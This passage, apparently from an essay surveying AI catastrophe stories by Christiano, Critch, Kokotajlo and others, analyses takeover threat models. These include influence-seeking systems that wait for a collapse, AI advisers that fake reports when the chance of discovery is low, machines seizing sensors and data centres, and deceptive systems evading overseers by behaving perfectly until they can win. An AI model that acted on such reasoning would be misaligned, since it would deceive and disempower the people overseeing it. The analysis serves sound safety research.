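| Company profits | Products worth having | Manipulated customers, captured regulators and theft |
| Advisers' reports of impact | Investments that change the world | Advisers who persuade investors that they have had an impact |
| Complaints and sense of security | Less crime | Hidden failures and suppressed complaints |
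| Whether laws seem to help | Laws that solve problems | Convincing stories about where the world is going |

For a while people notice these failures and choose better measures. As the economy becomes more complicated, they can no longer do this by reasoning, so they hand the job to machine learning too, again with an easily measured target. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Most people are getting richer, and well-informed people can reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' aims are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

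The beginning is easy to believe because much of it is familiar from ordinary lobbying and advertising, but the end is vaguer. In a comment on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording led readers to imagine a future without robot armies. Vox had interpreted this half of the post to mean that people become irrelevant, without necessarily dying out. Shulman pointed out that if AI systems keep control even when humanity unites against them, they must command military force that humanity can't overcome.

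### Systems that seek influence

The other half of the post concerns AI systems that try to expand their own influence. Developers might produce one by accident. Training searches through many ways of behaving and keeps whatever does well, and a system that wants influence has a reason to do well, since people give more responsibility to systems that perform. Its test scores would match those of a system that simply wanted to do its job.

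Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Seeking influence helps with many goals, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target, so such systems might be common. On the other hand, developers train a system by changing it gradually, so it might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to seek influence effectively. Even then, a little more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a better grasp of its goal would. He thought influence-seeking systems would very plausibly appear by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that nearly all systems would seek influence even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

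Influence-seeking AI systems are difficult to remove once they exist. Giving more power to systems that seem honest rewards them for seeming honest, whether or not they are. People would need other AI systems to detect the influence-seeking ones, and training could make those systems seek influence too.

For years the influence-seekers make themselves useful. An automated company occasionally disappears with its customers' money, or a police system resists being shut down, but people recover. Eventually the world depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. From then on, an influence-seeking system has more to gain in the aftermath of a collapse than by continuing to behave well. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a few failures, which put other systems in unfamiliar conditions, where they fail too.

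Ordinary faults rarely coincide like this. If 100 systems each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a given month, the chance that ten or more fail in the same month is less than one in ten million. Influence-seeking systems share a reason to change their behaviour at the same time, so their failures can coincide without any communication. Christiano also described a quieter ending, in which generals give an order, the automated army ignores it, and the generals' attempts to respond run into the same problem.

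Drexler's services offer only partial protection against this. Christiano thought building AI from parts people understand, instead of training one system to do a whole job, might prevent influence-seeking from arising. But he added that once it arose, a messy economy of many systems would give it more ways to spread.

### A world of good reports

Christiano's 2021 *Another (outer) alignment failure story* leaves out influence-seeking almost entirely. In it, AI systems run factories, warehouses and construction, choose investments, and design drones and other AI systems. People soon can't judge a factory design or a battle plan by looking at it, so they judge by results, which look good: products sell, account balances rise, and American cities stay safe in simulated wars.

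Then some of the results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because the drones can corrupt the city's communications and make everything look fine. People respond sensibly by penalising an AI system whenever they later discover a fraud, checking reports from the city against satellite images, auditing the auditors and putting up more cameras.

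These measures work well for some time. When criminals use drones to steal and kidnap, automated regulators trace each drone to somebody who has to pay for the damage. But AI systems design the regulations, build the cameras and maintain the records, and people understand less of this work each year. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and many people are enjoying beautiful new homes. Watchdog systems warn of danger, but people can no longer tell real warnings from those of a system that has learned to sound alarming.

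In the end, machines break into the sensors or destroy them too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize data centres and replace the training data with images of good news forever. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, leaving people dead or powerless while every report is perfect.

One reader remarked that much of the story would still make sense with "complex financial product" in place of AI, and was reminded of the run-up to the 2007–2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits the middle of the story, when people rely on ratings of things they don't understand. But in the financial crisis the losses eventually became visible because borrowers stopped paying, whereas the machines in Christiano's story control the evidence that would reveal the losses.

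### False reports without a hidden plan

The machines deceive people, but they don't need a secret goal to do it. Suppose an AI adviser's training gives it 80 points for a year of honest work. A faked report brings 100 points if nobody ever finds out and costs 1,000 if somebody does. If the probability of discovery is *q*, faking is worth

100(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*

This exceeds 80 only if *q* is below about 1.8%. While investigators catch a third of fakes, the adviser works honestly. If it later becomes able to fool nearly all investigators, faking becomes the better way to pursue the same goal, a high score.

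Heavier penalties and more cameras postpone this moment, but they also train systems to consider whether anyone will find out next year, not just next week. Christiano didn't think better sensors could solve the problem for good, because people can train systems only on what they can already measure. Someone has to imagine a new kind of cheating before anyone can build a sensor for it, and in the story people do this far too slowly.

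Agentic deception would arise if the systems generalised differently from their training. Christiano's two alternatives to the case in his story differ in what a system has to control.

| What the system has come to pursue | What it has to control |
|---|---|
| Results that people will judge to be good | Every sensor and record that people rely on |
| A good score for its own copy | The machines that the copy runs on |
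| An unrelated goal, for which it behaves well until it has power | Enough for people to be unable to take its resources back |

Only the last row describes agentic deception. Christiano expected both alternatives to lead to failure somewhat earlier, since a system wouldn't have to fool every camera in the world. More cameras would also do less to prevent failure.

The distinction matters for testing. A system that pursues high scores will probably cheat whenever it predicts that nobody can find out, so investigators can catch it by setting up a situation that only looks unmonitored. But a system with a long-term goal may behave well even in that situation, because one small gain isn't worth the risk of exposure. The difference shrinks by the end of the story, because seizing data centres without leaving a trace also takes a lot of planning.

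Christiano imagined the systems competing constantly, much as marketing systems for McDonald's and Burger King would compete for customers. But many of them score well if people see only good news, so they can all contribute to that result, whether or not they explicitly coordinate. A reader asked why an inspection system wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano replied that it would, if it could explain the danger in terms people understood. The plan succeeds only if it depends on things people can't understand even after someone points out every catch. He admitted that this was one way the story was more pessimistic than his usual expectations.

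### How likely Christiano thought it was

Critch asked Christiano which machines in the story were misaligned, and he answered, "I'd say that every single machine in the story is misaligned." Each looks for actions that people will later judge to be good, whether or not those actions give people what they want. The adviser can predict that its client will be angry to discover the Ponzi scheme. The watchdogs could explain what is going on, but instead they frighten or reassure people, depending on which they were built to do. The machines jointly achieve what each is trying to achieve, so the failure doesn't require a problem in how they interact.

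Christiano didn't regard the story as his main prediction. In it, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expected. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. This doesn't give the story a 10 to 20% chance, since all three would have to hold at once and the outcome depends partly on the other two. He also called it somewhat improbable that every system would generalise so neatly from its training.

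Christiano guessed that the change from a "kind-of-weird world" to one far beyond human understanding would take 3 to 30 years. His story takes about 3 years, which felt a bit fast to him. With more time, people and their AI assistants might solve the problem. He was also sceptical that society would be as competent as in the story, and suggested a messier version in which AI systems commit fraud everywhere and the institutions that should stop them collapse much earlier.

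His later remarks were closer to this story than to one of sudden attack. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described people handing over power to a collective system much stronger than they are. Eventually they can't take it back, because almost everyone acting in the world, including AI systems, doesn't want them to. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he called scheming a possible source of risk but thought the most likely scenarios involved a world where very few people understand the most important fields.

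### An automated chief executive and its board

Vanessa Kosoy, commenting under Critch's post, didn't see why his stories called for a new kind of research. The management assistants and automated organisations in them weren't serving their own users, which looked to her like the usual alignment problem. She agreed that many-agent worlds could raise further problems. Aligned systems with different owners might together produce a bad outcome. They might also have to compete with unaligned systems already in use, so they couldn't give up capability for safety.

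Christiano asked what an aligned company would do differently. He thought it would automate, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as its rivals, then use the proceeds for its shareholders. He couldn't find the point in the production web at which it would stop doing this. He asked why an aligned automated chief executive wouldn't explain the situation to a worried board, and why machines that kept the factories supplied with electricity wouldn't put the same effort into keeping their owners alive if oxygen was running out.

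Critch said he had meant the stories to show a bargaining failure, and that he should have written this more plainly. He then described how an executive might drift away from its board:

1. The automated executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its decisions.
2. The meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so the directors tell the executive to act without them.
3. The executive warns that its decisions will match their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway.
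4. Every board wishes that all the boards would stop doing this, but they don't reach an agreement, partly because competition law discourages one.

The pressure at the second step depends on how long a check takes. Another commenter suggested that Critch was imagining checks that take a few people a couple of days, while Christiano was imagining checks that become much harder as the systems become more capable. If a couple of days is enough, the executive starts out only slightly misaligned, but if a check takes a large part of the effort that went into training the executive, the executive was never close to what the board wanted.

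The third step is the weakest. Cancelling a meeting removes a chance to correct the executive's mistakes, but it doesn't take away what the executive already knows. The executive might misjudge how much risk the directors would accept in a new market, but it would still know that they want to breathe. Christiano thought it was a central example of misalignment for a system to behave well only when somebody can check, while understanding that its actions will kill its owners.

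One version of Critch's story survives this objection. Suppose 1,000 companies each use up a thousandth of the oxygen. An AI executive that stopped alone would save almost none of it and lose the company's business, so it might carry on even if it served its owners faithfully. But all 1,000 executives would tell their boards exactly what was happening. The directors would therefore know far more than those in the original production web, though they might still be unable to agree to stop.

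Another commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, or by ruining another company the same person has invested in. Boards that tell an AI system to maximise the share price may therefore regret getting what they asked for. This is a good reason to doubt that companies will give their systems sensible goals, but it isn't quite enough to defend Critch's claim. A system that kept raising the share price even when this killed its owners, knowing they would object, would still not be trying to do what they want.

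### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch objected that Christiano treated alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He thought of it as a quantity that research can increase but never make perfect, and he warned against treating a number very close to 1 as if it were 1:

1^1,000,000 = 1, but 0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

If a system has a 99.99% chance of acting acceptably on each of a million occasions, it will almost certainly fail at least once. Like Critch's earlier calculation of how safe each AI operation would have to be, this one is arithmetically correct but depends on two assumptions.

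One assumption is that failures are independent. Suppose instead that the million decisions fall into 1,000 types, and the system handles all decisions of one type equally well or equally badly. With the same 99.99% for each type, the chance of no failure is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. If every failure would come from a single shared flaw, the chance is 99.99%. Copies of one model probably share many of their flaws, so the true figure should be much higher than Critch's. But shared flaws are also dangerous because, when they appear, they appear in every copy at once, much like the correlated failure in Christiano's 2019 post.

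The other assumption is that a single failure is enough. On Critch's figures, a million decisions include about 100 bad ones on average. Most companies could survive that many if they were scattered over many years and subjects. The calculation is alarming only if one bad decision can't be undone, or if the bad decisions all push in the same direction.

Christiano was willing to discuss degrees of alignment, but he thought the systems in Critch's stories would be very poorly aligned, because they know they could do something much better for their owners and don't care.

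A commenter offered a clearer example of how slightly misaligned systems could do great harm together. In it, two AI systems each give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources, and they compete so ruthlessly that they make the Earth uninhabitable.

This depends on what ruthlessness achieves. Suppose all the systems together could reduce human values from 1 to 0, with each doing an equal share of the damage, and that the ruthless ones divide all the resources among themselves. With two systems, one that becomes ruthless alone loses 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from the damage to human values and gains only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 from the extra resources, so neither does. With 100 systems, it loses 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and gains 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. About 11 systems become ruthless before another would lose more than it gained by joining them, and human values fall by 11%. Critch was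 therefore right that small misalignments can matter more when there are many systems. The loss in this simple case is moderate, but it could still be fatal if the environment collapsed after 10% damage.

### What it costs to keep people

Critch thought that even with well-aligned systems, companies that aimed only to acquire more resources would outcompete companies that cared about people. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. He estimated that if one group saved 95% of its income and lived on the rest, while everyone else saved 99%, the group's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

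If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income that people save, the group's share is multiplied by

10,000^(95/99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

The loss is then nearer a third than a half, which helps Christiano's argument. But the result depends heavily on the savings rate, and Christiano put the world's current rate at only about 25%. If people kept saving 25% while their competitors saved everything, they would become ten times richer, but their share would fall to a thousandth of what it was (10,000^(0.25 − 1) = 0.001).

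Christiano's claim therefore holds if people become willing to save nearly all they earn. This would be easier in a very rich economy, where everyone could live comfortably on a small fraction of income. He added that taxes usually move far more wealth from savers to spenders than this difference would, though a tax needs a government willing and able to collect it.

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he worried about the early years. In his example, two cultures want to preserve human values, but one has a subculture that prefers efficiency. The subculture makes its culture more productive, so the other culture copies it to keep up. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders.

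Christiano asked why the subculture would be more productive if everyone's AI systems were aligned and people who cared about human welfare could invest too. Critch suggested that groups with simple, shared values find it easier to cooperate. Christiano replied that the companies in the production web compete for profit. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with a Chinese one would lose money, so competition would select against sharing. Critch answered that two monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is true, but companies that care about people could make the same deal.

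Critch and Russell's later point that fast companies prefer fast partners is a better answer, because a company that waits for human approval may lose business however much it saves. It would lose little if its owners trusted the AI system enough to let it act alone, so the amount of business lost by keeping people in charge depends largely on how well the owners have solved alignment.

### Who could make the bargain

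Critch thought the missing piece was an agreement between companies, or between countries, to stop giving up control. Kosoy suggested that people might not have to work out such agreements in advance. If they had AI systems that did what their owners wanted, they could ask those systems to design cooperative ones. The systems might even have reason to make themselves more cooperative if they estimated a small chance that others would do the same.

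The incentive exists if trying costs little. For the ten firms, a bargain is worth 7 to each, so a 1% chance of success would justify spending up to 0.07 on the attempt. But the systems would still face the firms' commitment problem, because each has to show the others that it has changed. The designers also need to finish before somebody makes a threat or starts a war that can't be undone. Kosoy acknowledged that these questions needed more research.

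Shulman was more confident that leaders would reach an agreement. A handful of governments control much of the world economy and even more of its AI industry. They regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were honest, they would tell leaders that continuing would kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. He thought leaders would respond to this more as they do to the threat of nuclear war than as they do to climate change. The situation would be harder if AI allowed small companies or countries to match the great powers.

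Critch thought there was at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom in this way, ending in human extinction this century. He put the chance of one AI-enabled power taking over the world at no more than about 3%. Shulman agreed that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He doubted that companies' boards could do it by accident unless their AI systems were badly misaligned.

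Another commenter tried to describe such an accident by changing Critch's flash war. In this version, the systems honestly recommend automatic retaliation because they are bad at predicting where it will lead. Intent alignment alone doesn't prevent honest mistakes of this kind. Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems. The commenter replied that leaders might trust a system in war because it had done well at everything else.

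### Choosing what to work on

Rohin Shah thought Critch and Christiano were describing much the same catastrophe, which Critch presented as a failure of coordination and Christiano as a failure of intent alignment. He thought both failures made the stories plausible, and that neither story would remain very plausible if people largely fixed one of the failures.

Christiano's replies to readers support this. One reader suggested using AI negotiators to arrange an international halt before people lost their understanding of the economy. Christiano said this wasn't infeasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the failure in his story. Critch described the problem as "failing to cooperate on alignment", and said that solving it required being good at both cooperation and alignment.

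If a catastrophe needs both failures, its probability is

P(misaligned systems) × P(no agreement to stop, given misaligned systems)

With invented values of 40% for the chance of misalignment and 50% for the chance of failing to agree, the risk is 20%. Research that lowers the chance of misalignment to 30% reduces the risk to 15%, while research that lowers the chance of failing to agree to 40% reduces it to 16%. The benefit depends on the proportion by which research can reduce either factor, so showing that one failure is the "real" cause wouldn't decide what to study. The formula also leaves out disasters that need only one failure, such as a war between countries whose AI systems are loyal but mistaken.

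Critch expected large technology companies to keep paying for intent alignment, so he thought a new researcher worried about extinction would do more good by studying bargaining and joint governance. He wasn't asking people like Christiano to change fields, and he said he would reconsider if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. Christiano pointed out that in Critch's own stories those companies are trying and failing. He also thought commercial incentives might not be enough to make systems safe, because customers and boards would be fairly happy with a misaligned system that appeared to do a good job. Few people worked on intent alignment at the time, and he doubted that the field could grow quickly enough if people waited until the problem was urgent.

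Christiano noticed another tension between Critch's 2020 argument that companies release AI systems mainly when they are reliable enough and his stories, in which companies adopt less reliable systems because they are more capable. Critch answered that "reliable enough" would mean reliable enough to give the owner a competitive advantage, which could fall well short of what humanity needs to survive. They agreed to leave the question open, and Critch noted that much of the information about companies' plans was confidential.

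They also disagreed about which research on cooperation would help. Christiano generally preferred work on agreements between today's people and institutions to technical work on groups of AI agents. Critch thought Christiano might be underestimating what technical tools could do for those institutions. Shah guessed that one more technical researcher would do somewhat more good in intent alignment, but he expected which subject the researcher found more interesting to matter more. Critch enthusiastically agreed about the importance of interest.

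## How speed, number of actors, agency and deception come apart

Critch and Christiano argued mostly about whether the AI systems in their stories serve their owners. The accounts written between 2014 and 2021 also differ in how quickly AI advances, how many actors end up with power, whether any machine has to be a goal-directed agent, and whether any machine hides its goals.

The table compares ten of these accounts. Christiano wrote the ones about poor measures, influence-seeking and false reports. Kokotajlo described the gradual race that one project wins. The production web, flash economy and flash war come from Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Open" means the text allows more than one answer, and "silent" means it gives none.

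| Account | Speed | Powerful actors | Needs a goal-directed agent? | Needs agentic deception? | Do systems serve their owners? | What kills or disempowers people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover (Bostrom) | Days or weeks | One | Yes | Yes | No | The system takes control |
| AI services (Drexler) | Open | Open | No | No | Usually | Misuse, or an agent that somebody builds |
| Poor measures | Gradual | Many | Yes | No | Only where owners can measure results | Institutions stop responding to people |
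| Influence-seeking | Gradual, then a sudden collapse | Many | Yes | Yes | No | Automated systems turn on people together |
| Gradual race, one winner | 10 to 100 times industrial speed | One | Open | Silent | Open | The winner's AI, if it is unaligned |
| ARCHES | Open | Open, probably several | No | No | Open | An unstoppable change to the environment |
| Production web | Years | Many | Yes | No | Disputed | Farmland, water and oxygen run out |
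| Flash economy | One to two years | Three by the end | Yes | Silent | Silent | Farmland, water and oxygen run out |
| Flash war | Fast | Two | No | No | Yes, until one malfunctions | All-out retaliation |
| False reports | About three years | Many | Yes | No | No | Machines seize the sensors and stop anyone who interferes |

A few of these entries are judgement calls. In the flash economy, for example, an automated organisation conceals that it runs several news sites, which is deceptive. But Critch doesn't say whether these organisations hide their goals from the people who set them up, and it isn't clear that they have owners.

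### Fast and slow, one and many

In Critch's grid of takeoffs, the two unipolar boxes say only "not this post", but other writers had already supplied stories for those.

| | One dominant actor | Several powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | A gradual race that one project wins | Production web |
| Fast takeoff | Sudden takeover | Flash economy and flash war |

Critch asked readers not to focus too much on speed. He thought harmful many-agent processes come from how interactions are structured, and can arise whether the agents are fast or slow. He also found it particularly plausible that several agents would be trading or fighting, however quickly events moved.

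The stories show that each combination is possible, but they don't explain why one occurs rather than another. The flash economy story suggests that the release of software may be one factor. CoinMart publishes its bargaining software on the first day, so dozens of developers can start from the same place. If it had kept the software secret, its own organisation might have been far ahead by the time anyone else had a working version.

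Whether one actor comes to dominate depends on how long the leader needs to turn its advantage into dominance and how long its rivals need to copy what it has. If the leader needs six months and its rivals need a year, the leader wins. If the leader publishes its code and copying takes a month, several actors survive, though AI is improving just as fast as before. If everything happens ten times more slowly than in the first case, so that dominance takes five years and copying takes ten, there is still one winner even though the takeoff is slow.

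Takeoff speed therefore affects the number of actors only if it changes one of these times more than the other, which it probably would. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to give competitors time to catch up, which makes sense if copying depends on hiring people, building data centres and stealing secrets, and these speed up less than AI research does. They didn't claim to know whether having many actors would be good overall, but thought it would at least keep the balance of power closer to the existing one for a while.

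The number of actors can also change partway through a scenario. In the flash economy, the fastest-growing of the three organisations might win if their agreement to divide the Earth broke down.

### How one project could win a gradual race

Kokotajlo's 2019 post argued that one project could pull ahead of all the others even if progress was steady. He drew on military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when iron-hulled steamships had arrived, and a single warship of a new type could often defeat every ship of the old type. He concluded that since the Industrial Revolution a lead of about thirty years would have been enough to conquer the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed shrinks to between about four months and three years, which companies often have.

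Kokotajlo answered the usual objection, that no project could out-invent the rest of the world combined, by arguing that a project wouldn't need to. Every project can use published ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has more ideas to work with than any single rival, even if the rivals together discover far more.

He expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because they depend on people and institutions that would work much as before. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. The leader also would not have to sell its inventions to survive. DeepMind, for example, was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

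Kokotajlo imagined the leading AI companies going quiet early in the takeoff, backed by enormous investments or government money. The front-runner's one-year lead might shrink to six months, but he thought that could be enough, because six months would then bring 15 to 150 years of industrial progress. That figure looks too high. At 10 to 100 times industrial speed, six months would bring 5 to 50 years of progress, and reaching thirty years would require at least 60 times industrial speed.

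Kokotajlo had borrowed Christiano's picture of the future, but Christiano thought Kokotajlo had misunderstood how companies grow. Companies that sell their technology can use the money to buy chips, energy and other companies' private inventions, so a company that hoards everything should fall behind them. Christiano also doubted that AI progress came mainly from a few brilliant people talking to one another. If it comes mostly from computing power, energy and data, the winner has to own a great deal of them, and a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would look more like a coalition of states than a company. He accepted that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily.

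Another researcher, Wei Dai, suggested that a company could get around part of this by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. This seems right, and AI companies now do much the same. But such a company no longer goes unnoticed, and its customers include its rivals, who also become more productive.

One reader pointed out that a lead long enough for Germany to conquer the world would not be long enough for a small company. A project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for roughly 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the rest of the world. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and ruled it three years later. The example shows that a small group can take over existing institutions instead of outgrowing them. It is weaker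 evidence about the role of technology, since Cortés also depended on large numbers of local allies.

### The flaw in the argument

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in his argument that none of these replies had identified. He had measured the leader's advantage sometimes in secret ideas and sometimes in years, and these measures change differently when progress speeds up. He compared the projects to identical cars joining a motorway. If one car enters the slip road three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the time between them stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind, representing published research, that pushes both cars equally, the time between them shrinks.

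Suppose the world discovers 30 important ideas a year at industrial speed, so a thirty-year lead is 900 ideas. At ten times that speed, the world discovers 300 a year, and the three-year lead that Kokotajlo thought sufficient is also 900 ideas. But a project that was three years ahead before the speed-up has only 90 secret ideas, so it must add another 810 while everyone is accelerating.

| Leader's share of new ideas | Time to add 810 at 10 times industrial speed | Time to add 810 at 100 times industrial speed |
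|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 30% | 9 years | About 11 months |

The calculation assumes that the leader keeps all its discoveries secret, that nobody steals or rediscovers them, and that everyone else publishes. It also leaves out the tendency of a project with more ideas to find new ones faster, which would shorten these times.

After finding the mistake, Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing about 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. On these numbers, that is plausible towards the upper end of his range of speeds but much less so at the lower end. He also thought that a company might gain control of a government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it. A single winner is therefore still possible under gradual progress, but only with a very large share of the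 research, very fast progress, or a route to power that doesn't depend on technology alone.

### Many systems, with and without hidden goals

Four of the accounts with several actors need no hidden goals: poor measures, the production web, the flash war and false reports. The influence-seeking account has just as many systems but requires deception, because the systems gain responsibility only by appearing loyal. So we can infer very little about whether any AI system is being deceptive from the fact that many will share the work.

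In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano explained that he left out deception because he cared about the kind of failure in the story in particular and wanted to keep the story simple. He also thought these failures were an important input into treachery. He was separating the two problems so that he could study one of them, which does not imply that he thought deception was unlikely.

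A single actor could also become dominant without any AI deceiving it. Suppose a company's entirely honest AI gives it a decisive lead, and the directors decide to use that lead to govern the world. Everyone else may be disempowered even though the AI has done what its owners wanted.

Speed affects how long a system needs to hide its goals and how likely it is to be caught. It needs to hide them only while people can still stop it. If it goes from harmless to unstoppable in a weekend, it hardly needs to hide anything. In a gradual takeoff it may have to hide its goals for years, which gives overseers more time to catch it. Suppose they have a 2% chance each month of exposing a deceptive system. It has a 94% chance of going undetected for three months (0.98³) but only about a 30% chance of going undetected for five years (0.98⁶⁰). If there are ten such systems and their chances are independent,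 the chance that all ten go undetected for five years is about 1 in 200,000.

This is the strongest argument that slow progress and many systems make deception less dangerous. But it depends on each system continuing to do something that overseers could detect. If a system behaves perfectly until it can win, overseers have nothing to detect, so the chance of catching it may be close to zero in any month and still very low over sixty months.

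In Christiano's story, whether a factory colludes with its auditors depends on how far ahead their AI systems look. If both systems look only a few months ahead, they file false accounts, somebody discovers the fraud, and people learn from it. If both can foresee the discovery, neither commits the fraud, and people get no warning.

### Agents, and what depends on them

The flash war is the clearest case of a catastrophe without a goal-directed machine. A detection system can raise a false alarm without planning anything, and two countries' rules for retaliation can then turn that alarm into a war. ARCHES likewise defined prepotence so that a self-copying machine with no plan could qualify. In most of the other stories, however, AI systems run companies, negotiate, invest and defend their facilities over long periods, so a world of many AI systems can contain agents as well as tools.

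A system can pursue a goal openly, so agency doesn't imply deception. But agentic deception requires a system that has a goal and chooses to hide it, so a world without agents would have none. Drexler's claim that people can have superhuman AI without agents therefore matters for deception as well. If people kept to bounded services, they would avoid this danger regardless of the number of providers, but if they turned the services into agents, having many providers would not remove it.

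Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on AI systems that seek power, saw their danger as largely separate from whether takeoff is fast or slow and whether there is one powerful system or many. He said he meant his analysis to cover all these cases, as long as the systems end up seeking power in ways that lead to catastrophe. His analysis still allows for some cases to be much more dangerous than others.

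### Possible combinations and probable ones

Takeoff speed and polarity appear to be *logically independent*, meaning that any answer about one is compatible with any answer about the other, since there is a coherent story for every box in the grid. For the reasons that Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave, they are probably not *statistically independent*, so learning the answer about one would change how likely the different answers about the other are.

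Suppose a fast takeoff has a probability of 0.4, and the probability that several actors keep decisive power is 0.4 if takeoff is fast and 0.8 if it is slow. These numbers are invented, but in this example takeoff speed is fairly strongly linked to the number of actors with decisive power.

| | One actor | Several actors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 24% | 16% | 40% |
| Slow takeoff | 12% | 48% | 60% |
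| Total | 36% | 64% | 100% |

The two familiar combinations, fast with one actor and slow with several, have a total probability of 72%, leaving 28% for other combinations. If speed and number of actors were statistically independent, and the overall probability of each speed and each number of actors stayed the same, that 28% would be 47%. The link between speed and number of actors therefore makes the other combinations less likely, but they are still likely enough to plan for.

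With the same numbers, someone unsure how fast takeoff will be should expect several actors with a probability of 64%. Becoming certain that takeoff will be slow should raise this to 80%, and becoming certain that it will be fast should lower it to 40%. These changes are substantial, but neither probability is high or low enough to settle whether there will be several actors.

Adding deception leaves even more cases outside the packages. Suppose AI systems hide their goals in 70% of the fast cases with one actor and in 30% of the slow cases with several. The sudden takeover with deception then has a probability of 0.24 × 0.7, or about 17%, and the gradual spread without deception has a probability of 0.48 × 0.7, or about 34%. Together they account for only about half of the total probability, even though the features are all correlated in the expected direction.

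### The differences as variables

In September 2021, Clarke and Martin classified seven of the stories by three main variables. *Speed* was whether AI abilities jump suddenly, far ahead of the past trend. *Polarity* was whether one system takes over or many do. *Alignment* was what the systems pursue, and whether this comes from outer or inner misalignment. In inner misalignment, a system ends up with a different goal from the one developers trained it on, as the influence-seeking systems do.

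Their list included two versions of the sudden takeover, one for each kind of misalignment. They doubted the difference would matter much in practice once a system was powerful enough to take over. They also ordered the slow stories by how far the systems' goals are from what people want, from poor measures through false reports and the production web to influence-seeking.

The worse the goal, the earlier people lose control, because a system that doesn't need good reports doesn't have to control the evidence first. But worse goals should also cause more visible accidents along the way, so the story needs stronger competitive pressure to explain why people keep using the systems. Clarke and Martin thought that in the mildest story there was perhaps an even chance that the machines would leave some people alone.

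In a follow-up, Martin examined what each story assumes about society. A sudden takeover requires an AI that can defeat the world starting from almost nothing, but little foolishness from anyone after its release, because no one has time to respond. In the slow stories, AI systems already run factories and armies, so they need less ability to take over. But these stories also require people to keep using dangerous systems for years despite the warnings, which is a strong claim about politics and business.

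This is more useful than asking which story sounds realistic, because it identifies what evidence to look for. Evidence that governments respond quickly to AI accidents should make the slow stories much less likely, but it hardly affects the probability of a takeover that finishes within a week. Evidence that AI abilities rarely jump should make such a takeover much less likely, but it hardly affects the slow stories. Martin also considered how well short-term fixes would work. If people can correct most bad behaviour as it appears, the slow stories become less likely, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for corrections.

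The classification defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions. The flash war doesn't fit this definition and isn't among the seven stories, which also leave out the case of loyal AI systems serving owners who can't reach an agreement. Clarke and Martin described the companies in the production web as systems trained on a crude goal, maximum production, whereas Critch had a bargaining failure in mind. The classification is closer to Christiano's reading of the story than to Critch's, because it treats alignment as a main variable and leaves conflict and cooperation between AI systems for later.

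### What researchers thought in 2020

Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett also surveyed AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and published a summary in June 2021. They wrote to 135 people, most of them at leading organisations in the field, and 75 replied. In the main question, they asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100% probability among five scenarios and "other".

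The five scenarios were a sudden takeover by one system (labelled "Superintelligence" in the survey), the two halves of Christiano's 2019 post, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for "other". A few people gave very high answers, which raised the averages to between 15% and 18% for the five and 25% for "other".

Respondents disagreed a great deal despite these similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave at least three of the options no more than 10% each. Their confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). 69% said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since entering the field.

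On average, survey respondents gave 16% to "Superintelligence", the scenario with a single system, and about 34% to Christiano's two scenarios, in which many systems take part. These figures don't show that respondents thought many actors a likelier danger than one, because "Superintelligence" also included a quick takeover and hostile goals, and someone who gave it a low figure might have doubted any of the three. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett noted that people might also have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first. The survey came before Critch's production web and Christiano's 2021 story, so respondents could only have put anything similar under "other".

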